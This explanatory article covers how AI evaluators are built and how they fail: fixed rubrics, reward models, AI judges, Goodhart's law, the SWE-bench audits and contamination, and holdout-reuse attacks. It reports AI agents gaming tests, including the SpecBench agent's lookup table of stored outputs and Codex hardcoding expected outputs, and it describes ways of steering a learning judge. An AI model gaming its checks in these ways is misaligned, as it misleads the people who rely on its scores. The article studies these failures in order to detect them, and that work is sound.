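# Fixed evaluation lists and evaluators that learn from experience: how each can be gamed, drift and miss things

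## Two ways to grade an AI system

AI evaluation means scoring what an AI system produces, either to find out how good the system is or to improve it. Some evaluators apply criteria that people wrote beforehand, as an exam marker applies an answer key. These criteria form a fixed list if nobody changes them while they are in use. An experience-based evaluator gets its standard from examples of good and bad work, users' ratings or earlier judgements. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic verdicts as a basis for comparing models, rewarding them during training and filtering their training data. A flaw in an evaluator can therefore affect the models themselves as well as their rankings.

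### Measuring and training

Grading for measurement does not change the model. A developer runs the model on a few hundred tasks, averages the results and reports a percentage. The value of that percentage depends on the test's construct validity, the extent to which the test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks for construct validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of the papers in that review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These checks matter when results are close. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the team behind Olmo 3, an open language model, found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of its tests even when nothing in the setup changed.

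Grading for training uses the score to change the model. The model being trained, which researchers call the policy, writes answers to a prompt. The evaluator scores them, an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. The score is a proxy for the quality that people care about, and it is the only information about quality that the algorithm receives. If a confident tone earns as many points as a correct explanation, the algorithm reinforces both equally.

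A little arithmetic gives a sense of how hard. In the standard form that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the second term is a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving the policy $\pi$ away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that 1% of the starting model's answers contain a trick worth two undeserved points, and that all answers are otherwise equal. With $\beta = 0.5$ the share of answers containing the trick rises to 36%. With $\beta = 0.25$ it rises to 97%. Somebody who had used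 the same evaluator only to measure the starting model would have had an average that was wrong by 0.02 points.

This is usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that the amount of harm depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that rare but very large gaps cause the harm.

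*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that, over the set of all randomised policies, this holds only if the proxy or the true reward is constant (leaving aside a proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does). A constant proxy is useless. The theorem is about what can happen, though, and a particular training run may never get near the bad policies. For any finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxies also exist. But simplifying a proxy cannot make it safe in general. Training far enough on an imperfect proxy can therefore cause true quality to stop rising and start falling, which is called overoptimisation.

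A benchmark can become a target through people's choices even if no algorithm trains on it, though this happens more slowly. Engineers at AI companies "hillclimb", in Lambert's word. They pick some benchmarks, adjust the model, keep the changes that raise the scores and try again. Outsiders cannot tell which public tests a company used this way and which it held back. Test items can also get into the training data, a problem known as contamination.

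### What does the scoring

The simplest evaluator is a test suite, a set of tasks whose results a program can check, for example by comparing a final number with the right one or executing a piece of code. For translation and summarising, where results are harder to check this way, researchers long made do with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the wording an answer shares with a reference text. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Generation to Judgment* that these metrics are inexpensive but do badly on open-ended work, where a good answer may share few words with the reference.

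A rubric grades open-ended work against weighted criteria for one task, each of which an answer meets or fails. (A checklist is a rubric of yes/no questions.) Some rubrics use numbers for the weights, such as 1 to 5 for things an answer should contain and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. Lambert prints a rubric for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Five of its ten items are hard rules, such as including exactly five artefacts and choosing each from a different culture and period. The other five are principles, such as engaging language, and a person, or more often a model, still has to decide whether the answer meets them.

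With a reward model nobody writes criteria at all. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then fit a language model with an extra output layer, which turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, to tens of thousands of such choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

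Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself and can't be compared with a 4.2 from another reward model. The formula also leaves out why people preferred an answer. If one person prefers short answers and another prefers thorough ones, both preferences go into the same score.

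An AI judge is a general language model prompted to grade. It may grade one answer alone or compare several, and return a score, a ranking or a selection. You et al. write the ordinary case as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where the verdict $\hat{y}$ depends on the work $x$ and on accompanying material $C$, such as a rubric, a reference answer or a few past gradings by humans. Instructions in the prompt do not always work. For example, a widely used prompt for comparing chat assistants tells the judge to disregard the order of the two answers, yet judges' verdicts are known to change with the order. Li et al. describe a common remedy, which is to ask twice with the answers swapped and record a tie if the verdicts disagree.

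Finally, a judge can have a store of past cases, a file or database that persists between gradings and supplies part of $C$ for each new one. It might hold old answers with their scores, complaints, or general lessons in plain prose. This resembles case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting stored solutions. Such stores are still uncommon. Among judges that gather their own evidence, You and colleagues found that most keep only a short buffer within a single run.

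### Fixed, frozen and accumulating

An evaluator can learn its standard from experience and then stop learning, although people often talk as if every evaluator were either written or still learning. A reward model gets its standard entirely from experience, but once its training ends it is frozen, meaning that it gives the same answer the same score until somebody replaces it. An AI judge is also frozen if its model version and prompt stay the same, even if the prompt includes past human gradings as examples.

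An accumulating evaluator changes as it grades new cases. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, built one called Learning While Evaluating. It keeps a running text of advice, which the model uses to write grading instructions for each new case. The model criticises its own judgement after each verdict, and after every four cases it uses these criticisms to revise the advice. It therefore grades case 400 with different instructions from case 4, and the results depend on the order of the cases.

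Anyone can read a fixed list and dispute its criteria. Nobody can read a frozen evaluator's standard that way, but testers can probe it, and what they learn about how it grades a given answer stays true. An accumulating evaluator changes with experience, so results from last month's probe may no longer describe how it grades.

Freezing an evaluator also has a drawback, because it can fall behind the system it grades. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compared AI agents trained with a frozen critic, a model that comments on the agent's attempts, to agents whose critic kept learning. On a simulated shopping task, the agent with the frozen critic looked strong early on, but the agent with the learning critic later overtook it, probably because the remaining mistakes had become subtler than the ones the frozen critic had learned to catch. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*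 (2026) gives another reason to expect this. As the model being trained improves, its answers become closer in quality, and evaluators are least reliable when the answers they compare are close.

An evaluator that people believe is frozen may also be changing, because many AI judges run on a company's servers and the company can update them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how five pairs of model versions scored essays. How harshly they scored shifted in all five pairs, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

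### One shop, two graders

Suppose an online lamp shop uses an AI model to answer customers' emails. The shop first grades the replies with a ten-item list: whether the reply uses the customer's name, quotes the order number, apologises, restates the problem, offers a remedy, gives a date for it, states the 14-day refund window, stays under 150 words, avoids spelling mistakes and ends with a contact address.

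Manipulability is how much the graded party can raise its score without raising quality. The list gives a point for any date, even an invented one. A policy that promises a new lamp by Friday when the lamp is out of stock still gets the point, and training on the list would make such promises more common.

A coverage gap is a kind of failure or success for which the evaluator has no item, criterion or example. Suppose a customer writes that her lamp gave her an electric shock. The reply offers a replacement but never tells her to unplug the lamp, and it scores ten out of ten because no criterion covers the missing warning. It would get the same score every time, but *EvalSafetyGap* notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while under-covering its subject. To look for gaps, *RubricCraft* (2026) suggests collecting several attempts at one task and searching for differences that matter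 but that no criterion registers. In the lamp example, comparing a reply that includes the safety warning with one that doesn't would reveal the gap, because both would score ten.

Drift is a change in what a score means while the work being scored stays the same. It can affect fixed lists as well as evaluators that change. Suppose the shop extends its refund window to 30 days but doesn't update the list. A reply identical to last month's still scores ten, even though what it says about refunds is now false.

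Now suppose the shop replaces the list with an AI judge that uses past complaints. Whenever a customer complains about a reply, software saves the complaint with the reply. Each time the judge grades a new reply, its prompt includes the five most similar complaints. Once a customer complains about the electric shock, later replies without a safety warning lose marks, even though nobody has written a new list item. But the judge misses problems that customers don't complain about. A customer who gets a refund she wasn't entitled to will keep quiet, and so will one who never learns that the shop owed her more.

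The policy can raise its score here by preventing complaints instead of solving problems, for instance by attaching a voucher to every reply. Unlike the list, this evaluator can also be gamed by changing its standard. If twenty customers who missed the refund deadline complained about every polite refusal, polite refusals to any customer would start to score badly. A policy in training might cause a similar change through the replies it sends.

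Drift also looks different when the judge learns from experience. The same reply scores eight in May and five in June, because forty complaints about late deliveries came in between. The shop cannot tell from the scores alone whether the judge now reflects something true about its customers or one bad week at the courier. An anchor set can show that the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) defines it as a fixed collection of items with unchanging human labels, which the current judge re-scores at regular intervals, so any change in those scores must come from the judge. The anchor set cannot show whether the change was a mistake, since the human labels may themselves be out of date if the refund rules have changed.

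### Four questions for any evaluator

1. Who sets the standard?
2. What does the evaluator keep between gradings?
3. Who can write to what it keeps?
4. What outside truth corrects it?

A manager set the standard for the lamp shop's list, and the customers who complain set it for the judge. The two approaches are not completely separate, because people who write criteria also learn by grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied people who were building automatic checks for language-model outputs. They needed criteria to start grading, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were, and several added new ones when they saw a new type of bad output. A list written before its author has read any outputs is therefore probably a first draft, even if it stays in use for years.

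The list keeps nothing from one reply to the next. A reward model keeps its parameters, which the people who compared answers could influence only until training ended. The complaint store keeps every complaint, and anyone with an email address can add to it. You et al. sort evaluators' memories in a similar way, by what they hold, how later steps read them and what event triggers an update. The trigger deserves more attention than it usually gets. If the shop filed a complaint only after an employee had confirmed it, the twenty customers with late refunds would find it much harder to get their complaints into the store.

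Outside truth is evidence that comes from neither the evaluator nor the model it grades, such as whether a program runs or crashes, a human expert's label, or a customer's return of a product. Learning While Evaluating uses none while it runs, because its evaluator learns only by criticizing its own verdicts. In tests by Jwa and colleagues, the basic version raised the evaluator's accuracy on one benchmark and slightly lowered it on another. A variant that learns only from cases where the verdict changes with the order of the answers raised accuracy on both. The evaluator never saw the benchmarks' answer keys, which were needed to tell whether learning had made it more or less accurate.

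## SWE-bench: a fixed test list wears out

SWE-bench is the best-known test of whether AI models can repair real software, and it is close to a pure fixed list. Programmers wrote the tests before any grading began, and a computer runs them. Whether code works can also be checked about as objectively as anything in AI evaluation. A fixed list should therefore work well here, and SWE-bench did for a while.

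### What a task consists of

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Users report bugs or ask for features in posts called issues. People propose changes to the code, called pull requests, and the project's maintainers accept or decline them. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change and kept a task only if at least one test failed without the change and passed with it. This left 2,294 tasks.

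The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It writes a patch, a file listing the lines to change. A program applies the patch and runs the tests that the original fix turned from failing to passing, along with a median of 51 others per task that check whether older features still work. The model solves the task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks solved. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

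Some of those tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to remove them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon included their models' scores on it in launch announcements. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the list.

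### Tests that reject good fixes and accept bad ones

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was an overly narrow test, which requires a detail of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. In one task, the issue is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to read type hints. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports but the issue doesn't mention. A patch that does exactly what the user wanted but uses a different function name makes the test file crash at that import.

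Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests that check for things the description doesn't ask for. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs in the function `nthroot_mod`. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had assorted problems.

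Both flaws come from how the list was assembled. The programmer who wrote a pull request also wrote its tests, to check one fix that colleagues had discussed. The tests were not designed to accept every correct fix an outsider might write.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full list. That is still well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain (2025) estimated earlier in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of them invalid. Part of the difference is probably due to how strict the reviewers were, since they had to decide how much a programmer should infer from a project's conventions. If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already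 within three points of it.

OpenAI audited tasks that models had failed, so its audit could reveal little about undeserved passes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for these by adding tests for code that the old tests never reached, and by generating plausible but wrong patches to find mistakes that the old tests missed. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place. Some of these rejections may be wrong too, because new tests can be as narrow as old ones. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that most of the repair tests a language model wrote for such tasks rejected even the original human fix.

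The list also leaves out most of software engineering, so a model could score 100% without ever having designed a new system. Brand and Denain point out that nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of all the tasks within an hour each.

### Models that can reproduce the answers

The tasks, the fixes and the discussions around them are all public, and AI companies train on public code. To find out how much of this material models had memorized, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task description, the reference fix and the tests, and up to 15 turns to try different prompts. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had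 not revealed the answer.

All three models could reproduce reference fixes for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the class, the method and the exact new condition from a fragment of one task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another fix had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, returned the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

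These examples show that contamination occurred, but not how much it raised scores. A better clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that is not in the task description. The model's written reasoning mentions that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Such a narrow test favours contaminated models, because a model trained on the release notes passes where a capable programmer who has never seen the project fails.

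This is drift, even though nobody has edited the list. The same patch gets the same mark as in 2024, but the mark is now weaker evidence of skill. Jimenez and colleagues checked for a similar problem in 2023. Claude 2, when given the right files to edit, solved 4.87% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones, and they concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" by reproducing newer versions of the code. They may well have been right about the models of that year, but a list that is clean when it comes out can be contaminated three years later.

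### The replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Pro had looked much harder than Verified. In early results from Scale Labs, GPT-5 led on Pro with 23.3%, while most top models scored over 70% on Verified. Eight months later, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks was 80.3%.

OpenAI audited this list too, in July 2026, and described the process in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each one, running tests and looking for conventions in nearby files that might have told a careful programmer what to do. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each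 flagged task. The review using agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the list), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the list was broken and withdrew its recommendation, five months after making it.

The true share could be higher, because neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, as the engineers found, a model that solves every sound task scores 65.9%, so at least 14.4 points of the 80.3% score must have come from broken tasks. The engineers gave weak tests, which an incomplete fix can pass, as the main problem for only 9.4% of the benchmark. At least five points must therefore have come from tasks with over-strict tests or poor instructions, where a model has to guess well or already know the answer.

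Memorisation is a plausible explanation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI itself had attached a warning about memorisation to GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score when it announced the model's launch in April. Ganhotra also complains that OpenAI never published its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit. With those verdicts, anyone could recompute old scores on the sound tasks alone.

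The agents in OpenAI's audit read tests and decided whether they were fair, which made them AI judges. OpenAI was therefore using an experience-based evaluator to check a fixed list. The agents made checking on this scale affordable, but they were more lenient than the engineers, particularly about weak tests.

### How a secret test leaks through use

Keeping the tests and answers secret would prevent most contamination, but some information would still leak slowly. Each score a developer sees reveals a little about the test and can influence the developer's next decision.

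In statistics, a holdout set is a test set that nobody trains on. If a model is built without any reference to the holdout, its score there is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on new cases. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when people reuse one holdout and choose each new model in light of earlier results. The score is then no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, even if every step is honest, because the model now depends on the holdout.

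Picking the best of many attempts is the mildest case. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and a model's true accuracy is 80%. The standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 points. Now suppose a company has 100 variants of the model, all exactly as good as each other, whose errors are independent. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant would score about 84.5%. The company would announce a gain of 4.5 points that doesn't exist. Variants of one model usually fail many of the same items, which shrinks the effect. With a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, the excess would be about 2.2 points. Private testing of many variants can distort public rankings in the same way.

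Someone who combines past attempts can inflate their score much more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions where entrants submit lists of answers and see their scores. The attacker submits random answers to yes/no questions, keeps every submission that scores at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The kept submissions match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these slight advantages. After 1,000 random submissions to a 500-question test, the best single one would score about 57%, but the majority vote would score about 78%. On new questions, the majority vote would still get 50%, because it contains no knowledge of the subject.

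In general, the error from this attack grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, while picking the best of $k$ gives an error of only about $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. Nobody can average random software patches this way, but engineers who repeatedly tune a system to raise its benchmark score also accumulate small advantages, some of which are luck.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is the Ladder mechanism, which limits what entrants learn from each submission. It announces a new score only if the score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is two points and an entrant's best score is 80%. If the next submission gets 81.2%, the mechanism announces 80% again, and the entrant can't tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse. If it gets 82.4%,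 the mechanism announces 82%. The announced score can rise at most 50 times between 0 and 100, so entrants learn very little however many submissions they make. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best announced score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, roughly as $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples.

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, also limits what the developer learns from the holdout. It compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the holdout. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. If not, the developer gets the holdout result with random noise added. The developer can then query the holdout a number of times exponential in its size, provided they don't overfit too often.

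These methods have limits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one competitor holds. Both methods also require that only the host has the answers. SWE-bench's tests are public, so developers can run them as often as they like without any host knowing.

### The case for keeping the list

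On this account, years of competition on one test set should have made its scores worthless. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that image-recognition researchers had competed on for most of a decade. They built a new test set with photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original labelling instructions, and ran dozens of old and new models on it.

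Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 points for most of them. But the order hardly changed. AlexNet, a famous model from 2012, was 64th on the old test and 64th on the new one. The best model on the old test came third on the new one, with 72.2% instead of 82.9%. A straight line fitted the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

Each point gained on the old test was worth 1.11 points on the new one, so higher-scoring models lost less. If researchers had been fitting their models to the quirks of the old photographs, the later models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse of the old test was an unlikely cause of the drop, and that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the scores almost exactly matched the old ones.

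Blum and Hardt offer a reason why reusing a test can do so little harm. People who use a test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are applying Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, by hand. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a competition on the website Kaggle with 1,785 valid submissions, and applying the Ladder barely changed the ranking.

So a fixed list can give misleading scores and still rank models correctly. It is uncertain how far this applies to SWE-bench. ImageNet's competitors used test scores to tune their models but did not normally train on the test photographs, whereas a language model may have been trained on the fix for a SWE-bench task. If one company's training data contained more of the fixes than another's, contamination would change the ranking as well as the scores. The leading agent's fall to fifth place under Yu and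 colleagues' stronger tests is only weak evidence of this, because with 500 tasks each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, and agents near the top can trade places by chance.

Scores can also change with the test setup, even when the task list stays the same. Models work on these tasks through a scaffold, the software that lets them open files and run commands. Brand and Denain cite a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% for Claude 3.7 when it used a custom scaffold. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits. It therefore re-ran key models and now shows only the new results by default.

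Still, a written list can be repaired. Engineers can delete the task that requires `get_annotation`, and anyone who kept the old patches can regrade them.

### Replacing the list regularly

An obvious remedy for lists that wear out is to keep replacing them. In one popular version, called dynamic benchmarking, people find examples that the current best model gets wrong, add them to the benchmark, and repeat the process once better models arrive.

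Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how far this can go under two generous assumptions: model builders can always get the error rate down to some level $\epsilon$ on whatever data they have, and annotators can always find the current model's mistakes. After three rounds, a majority vote of the three models has an error of order $\epsilon^2$, provided the starting data resemble the cases of interest. If $\epsilon$ is 10%, that is on the order of 1%. Further rounds are not guaranteed to reduce the error more, and in some cases they constructed, it never falls below $\epsilon^2/8$, however long the process runs. As the pool of examples grows, a model can meet its target on the whole pool and still fail on examples that earlier models had learned. In simulations on image and language data, the error also levelled off above zero.

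A more elaborate design runs several such sequences and combines their results. It guarantees an error of order $\epsilon^3$, but even its smallest version takes nine rounds of data collection.

Mistaken labels make the problem worse. No model can reliably get a randomly labelled example right, so every search for the model's failures finds these examples again. Shirali and colleagues prove that such examples can grow from a small part of the original data to a substantial fraction of the benchmark. The same concentration appears in SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks, but those 82 made up 59.4% of the tasks that o3 kept failing. A new version built from the tasks that strong models still failed would have started with mostly flawed tasks.

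The theory covers benchmarks that collect failures, not those that draw a new random sample of tasks each year. Drawing a new sample avoids the problem the theory describes and, for a time, contamination. Jimenez and colleagues designed their pipeline to allow this, since it can turn recent pull requests into tasks that no existing model has trained on. But a similar pipeline can repeat the same flaws, as SWE-bench Pro's did, so each new list needs its own audit. Scores on different lists are also hard to compare. Recht and colleagues copied a test set as closely as they could, and models still scored 11 points lower on the copy. Unless two lists share some items as an anchor set, a drop of 11 points from last year's list to this year's might only mean that the new list is harder.

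### Tests and judges as detectors of cheating

An agent can also pass tests by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs into its program or editing the test file. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents in a security test had tried to learn how the test was scored.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible tests can be gamed. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks. Each task had tests the agent could see, which covered one feature at a time, and hidden tests that combined the same features. Every agent scored close to 100% on the visible tests. On one task, writing a C compiler, an agent wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and printed their stored results. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written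 a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded it because it kept whichever version did best on the visible tests.

Such plain cheating was rare. Most of the gap between visible and hidden scores came from programs whose features worked separately but failed when used together, like a database that scored 100% on visible tests and 35% on hidden ones. Adding tests that combine features to the visible set cut the database task's gap from 35 points to 9, but raised the compiler task's gap by 25 points. Hidden tests therefore measure how much visible scores overstate performance, but not whether the cause is cheating or an honest failure.

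In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared held-out tests with AI judges as ways to detect cheating. They gave coding agents 154 hard competition problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. They held back up to ten tests per problem, and asked several AI judges to read the problem and the final program and say whether the agent had cheated. People then reviewed every case that any method had flagged.

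The hidden tests made mistakes in both directions. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Ten were cheats or shortcuts that don't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcuts passed every visible and hidden test. The best judges did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and GPT-4.1 made no errors. However, the data contained only 12 true cases, and these would not include a cheat that every method missed.

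Flawed tests also seem to encourage cheating. For nine of the problems, the tests rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex wrote expected outputs into its program on 44.4% of these, compared with 0.7% of the problems with sound tests. The sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect when honest work can't pass. The judges were also less accurate on these nine problems, partly because it is unclear what should count as cheating.

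Judges have done worse on bigger and messier work. Zhao and colleagues cite a collection of 517 recorded agent runs on which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the cheating. The study behind it, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), found that judges put too much weight on signs that the user was satisfied and often mistook deliberately hollow programs for poor engineering. Judges can also be too quick to conclude that a problem is fixed. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a judge reported that new tests had closed the loopholes in seven of eight exploitable tasks, but running the tests confirmed this for only one.

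A frozen judge may become less reliable as agents improve. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three judges assess patches from 35 agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks and compared their verdicts with the test results. The stronger the agent, the more often the judges accepted patches that had failed the tests. In eight of 60 comparisons between an agent and its successor, a judge's verdicts showed a clear improvement that the tests could not establish. But Li's tests come from the same list that OpenAI found to be flawed. When a strong agent's patch fails because a test wrongly requires a function called `get_annotation`, a judge is right to accept it. Finding out how much of the trend this explains would require human review of the patches, which Li reports is still pending.

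*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), a small study outside coding, suggests how the two methods might divide the work. Simple fixed rules caught every trick their author had thought of, while a capable AI judge missed some of them. When agents used a trick that neither the rules nor the judge's instructions named, the judge usually described the agents' actions correctly but did not flag them as manipulation.

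## Rubrics: a written list applied by an AI judge

Most requests to a language model have no test suite. A program can test a code patch, but it can't decide whether advice about a feverish baby is sound and clear. A rubric splits that decision between a fixed list of criteria and an AI judge, which is an experience-based evaluator. In the simplest setup, neither changes during training.

### From criteria to a score

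Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. An answer earns the points for a negatively weighted criterion by avoiding what the criterion describes. The score runs from 0 to 1.

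Suppose the rubric for replies to the lamp shop's customer who got an electric shock has three criteria: the reply tells her to unplug the lamp (weight 5), it offers a replacement or refund (3), and it promises a delivery date the shop can't meet (−2). If a reply promises a new lamp by Friday when the lamp is out of stock, and never mentions unplugging the old one, it scores (0 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.3. A blank reply scores 0.2, because it earns 2 points for making no false promise.

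If the reply also says "please take care with the old lamp" and the judge wrongly accepts this as the warning, the score rises to 0.8. Incomplete rubrics cause a different problem. Suppose a reply gives the warning, offers a refund and promises no date, but also says the lamp will be safe once it cools down. It scores 1.0 because no criterion covers false safety advice. A more careful judge would reject the vague warning in the first reply but would still give the second reply full marks.

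### Checklists against reward models

The best evidence for written criteria comes from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations and had small models write answers of varying quality to each one. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then read the answers to each instruction and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail, weighting each item from 0 to 100.

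Viswanathan and colleagues used the same large model as the judge. It scored each answer on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and they averaged the scores. For items that code can check exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they then averaged the judge's score with a program's result. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some item and trained the policy to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

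They also trained the policy on preferences from two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and from the same judge without a checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
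| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 |

Checklist feedback was the only method tested that improved the model on all five benchmarks. Some gains were small, such as 0.1 points on the strictest version of IFEval. The last column shows that the same judge made the model slightly worse on every benchmark when it had no checklist. The programs explain only part of the difference, since checklists without programs still reached 73.8 on FollowBench.

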